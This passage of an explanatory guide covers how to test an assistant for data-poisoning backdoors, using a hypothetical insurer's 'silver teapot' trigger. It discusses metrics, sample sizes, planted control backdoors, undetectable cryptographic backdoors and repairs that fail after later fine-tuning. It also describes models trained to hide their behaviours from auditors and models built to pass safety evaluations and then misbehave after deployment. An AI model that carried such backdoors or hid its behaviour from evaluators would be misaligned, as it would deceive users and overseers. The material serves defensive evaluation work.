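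Benchmarks of general ability can't replace any of the trigger checks. None of their questions contain "silver teapot", so the backdoor doesn't affect the score, however reliably it works. The largest poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained did slightly better than the clean one on one measure, getting the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time compared with 64.6%. Benchmarks are still useful for checking whether a repair has damaged the model.

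### Counting good answers as well as attacks

A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because it usually measures only how often the model gives one particular output. An analysis from May 2026 shows how large the error can be. The researcher trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current year: 2024", then tried two published repairs. One switches off the attention heads most responsible for the backdoor, and the other subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the activity in one layer.

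The usual measure was the share of answers to 256 triggered prompts that contained that exact reply. With 32 heads switched off, the share for Llama was about 65%. This made the remedy look partly successful because another 58 answers, which contained some variation of "We are sorry", were counted as cures. When the researcher counted every kind of refusal, the attack's success rate was about 99%.

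To see whether the models had become useful again, the researcher had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and then calculated

behavioural attack success rate = 1 − (share of good answers after repair / share expected without the backdoor)

With the vector repair, 30.47% of Llama's answers were good, still 53.6% below the expected 65.63%. The table shows how much the vector repair reduced each measure, using the best layer for that measure.

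| Model | Reduction in the exact reply | Reduction in the behavioural rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 28% |

The two measures also gave different best places to apply the repair. Layer 20 was the best place in Llama when judged by the exact reply, but 69.5% of the answers there were a slightly shorter apology. Repairing layer 11 instead gave ten times as many good answers. Switching off heads also made both models start refusing some harmless prompts that had no trigger.

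The sorting seems reliable. On 280 answers that the researcher also labelled by hand, the judging model was right 95.4% of the time, about as often as the researcher. But the evidence covers only two small models and one backdoor, and the behavioural rate can't distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage done by the repair. The insurer needs to know which it has, because an assistant damaged by the repair is a smaller problem than one an attacker can control. It should record German replies, refusals and wrong answers separately.

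A trigger can also survive but set off a different behaviour, as it did in about 19% of the experiments in which Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor. Testing only for the original behaviour would have missed this.

Kim and colleagues set a better goal: the repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent. The insurer's usefulness check tests this directly. They also measure how much a repair changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

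KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token in one version of the model, and *q* is its probability in the other. If nothing changes, the result is zero. If there are only two possible tokens and the more likely one falls from 90% to 80%, the result is about 0.037. This measure suits a model with edited weights. A model retrained from scratch will differ from the old one almost everywhere, so a high value would be weak evidence about the backdoor.

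### How many answers are enough

As in the earlier comparison of model versions, a backdoor that fires with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of producing no German in *n* independent tests. After a test with no hits, the usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If there are no hits, the upper bound is about 9.5% after 30 tests, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

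The right number of tests depends on the possible harm. A 1% chance of a German reply is tolerable, but a 1% chance of sending out passwords is too high, because an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The usual margin-of-error formula fails here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no hits. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. For 300 tests without a hit, the 95% Wilson interval has an upper limit of about 1.3%, compared with 1.2% for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact alternative. The choice of interval matters much less than the number of tests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when harmful outputs are rare, showing that their rate is above zero takes an extremely large number of samples.

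One of the weaker backdoors that Hu and colleagues detected gives a sense of the scale. Their largest model, when trained with 2,500 poisoned documents, produced the malicious command for 1.4% of triggered prompts, counting any hit in 32 answers. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such prompt, a tester needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.014) ≈ 213 prompts

The test sampled 32 answers to each of 213 prompts, for a total of 6,816. A test of 100 prompts with one answer each would have missed the backdoor about 93% of the time.

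The same model produced the command in 0.07% of single answers. At that rate, about 4,300 answers would be enough if each came from a different prompt. Some prompts are much more likely than others to trigger the backdoor, so a tester with a fixed budget should usually test more prompts rather than collect more answers per prompt.

All these calculations assume that the test includes the trigger. If an unknown trigger appears in one in a million ordinary messages and always works, the insurer would need to test about three million messages for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Testing a huge number of ordinary messages therefore shows that customers rarely set off a backdoor by accident, but this is little protection against an attacker who knows the phrase and needs to send it only once.

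### Planting a backdoor to check the tests

A search for unknown triggers that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be clean or the search may have missed a backdoor. A positive control helps tell these apart. The insurer plants a harmless backdoor in a copy of its model and sees whether the testers find it. For example, it could train the copy to end its replies with a line about the weather whenever a message mentions a "brass lantern". The testers shouldn't know the phrase, and some of the copies they examine should have no backdoor, so that the insurer can also measure false alarms.

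One control is too few to estimate the testers' success rate. If they find all 20 planted backdoors, their true success rate on similar ones is probably at least 86%. If they find 18, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Training an adapter costs about $30, so 20 controls would cost the insurer roughly $600 in computing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which discusses planted test items more generally, recommends reporting their detection rate and false alarms separately from a model's ordinary accuracy.

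In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing methods on this principle. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Some of these behaviours showed up in ordinary answers, so a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would probably be harder to find.

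The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. The insurer's poison came in conversations, so its controls should also use conversations to plant the behaviour.

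The insurer can also use controls to test the remedy. To check its screening, it can add 60 "brass lantern" records to a copy of the raw data, run the whole process from screening to training, and test the resulting adapter with the phrase. To check a repair that doesn't require knowing the trigger, it can plant the control in a copy of the poisoned model and repair that copy.

A remedy that removes the control backdoor may still miss the attacker's. When Huang and colleagues removed one of several backdoors from a model, another survived in 8 of 60 cases. Planting a control can also accidentally erase the original backdoor, so the insurer should test for "silver teapot" on the model it will release, not on the copy with the planted control.

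### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a tester cannot always find a backdoor, even with ample time. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company makes the model approve any application that contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It can then sell applicants a service that changes a few minor digits in their applications to form a valid signature.

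A tester who can only send applications and read the decisions would have to forge a signature to find an input on which this model differs from an honest one. If the signature scheme is secure, that is infeasible. Even seeing an application with a valid signature wouldn't help the tester make another.

Access to the weights doesn't always help either. In a second construction, the company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Even with the weights and the training data, a tester could then find the backdoor in two simple types of model only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

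These proofs concern classifiers trained by the attacker. The danger isn't limited to simple models, since other researchers have built cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No amount of testing can therefore make an owner certain about a finished model from an untrustworthy supplier.

Someone who poisons training text is in a weaker position, because they control neither the weights nor the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning are likely to be detectable. But they base this on spectral signatures, a filter that correctly labelled poison has since evaded.

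Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that when an attacker's labelled examples teach a model which inputs should set off a backdoor, a defender can train a model to recognise those inputs about as accurately. The defender needs as many examples as the attacker used, each marked as triggering or not, and runs the same training. A trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the poisoned model to learn.

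Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Neither side's models did better than guessing on new inputs, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

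The proof helps only a defender who already has representative examples of triggered inputs. It does not show how to find the first one, or how to detect or remove a backdoor. It also covers only rules that the model learns from labelled examples. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison stated its rule in prose, so the proof may not apply to it, although that rule was about file paths and far simpler than a cryptographic one.

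The insurer has the phrase "silver teapot" and the old assistant, so it can produce thousands of labelled examples and learn fairly precisely what sets off that backdoor. It has no examples for a second trigger that nobody has seen, so it can't rule one out, even though cryptography isn't the obstacle.

### Repeating the test after later training

A passing result applies only to the version of the model the insurer tested. In *All-in-One* (2026), researchers used harmless data to fine-tune a Llama model that had a dormant backdoor. Training on Wikipedia text activated the backdoor within 100 steps, after which the attack succeeded 93% of the time. When they used programming examples instead, the success rate peaked at 14% and fell to zero by step 400. The attack wasn't designed to respond to fine-tuning. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models designed to do well in safety evaluations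 and then change their behavior once a customer fine-tunes them, for instance by inserting advertisements.

In both cases the attacker had prepared the whole model, so the lesson applies most directly to base models from unfamiliar publishers. But the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining also grew much stronger during ordinary fine-tuning. The insurer should therefore repeat the trigger checks every time after it retrains, merges or compresses the assistant.

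A backdoor can return after a model is repaired. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that after repairs based on pruning, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned more slowly after the paper's own repair. If the insurer keeps a repaired model and updates it with customers' feedback, a handful of poisoned records that screening misses could restore the backdoor.

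### The release record

The release record should let someone who wasn't involved repeat the tests and see their limits. An entry such as "backdoor test passed" is useless a year later, when nobody remembers which phrase the testers used or how many answers they drew. The insurer's record might contain the following, with invented results:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Files | Hashes of the base model, adapter and chat template, and the version of the training data |
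| Remedy | New adapter trained from the untouched base, without any of the 5,000 conversations from the affected supplier |
| Settings | The same instructions and word-choice settings as in service |
| Known trigger | "silver teapot" in 300 messages, one answer each: no German replies, 95% upper bound 1% |
| Variants | 20 listed phrases, 300 messages each: no German replies |
| Comparison | Refused 288 of 300 harmful requests; the reference model refused 290 |
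| Positive controls | Testers found 18 of 20 planted backdoors; both misses had a writing style as the trigger |
| Unknown triggers | Searches found none, but the insurer cannot rule them out |
| Next test | After any further training, merging or compression, or a change of template |

The person who approves the release should sign the record, including the entry on unknown triggers. If the assistant later starts answering some other phrase in German, investigators can begin with the two controls the testers missed.
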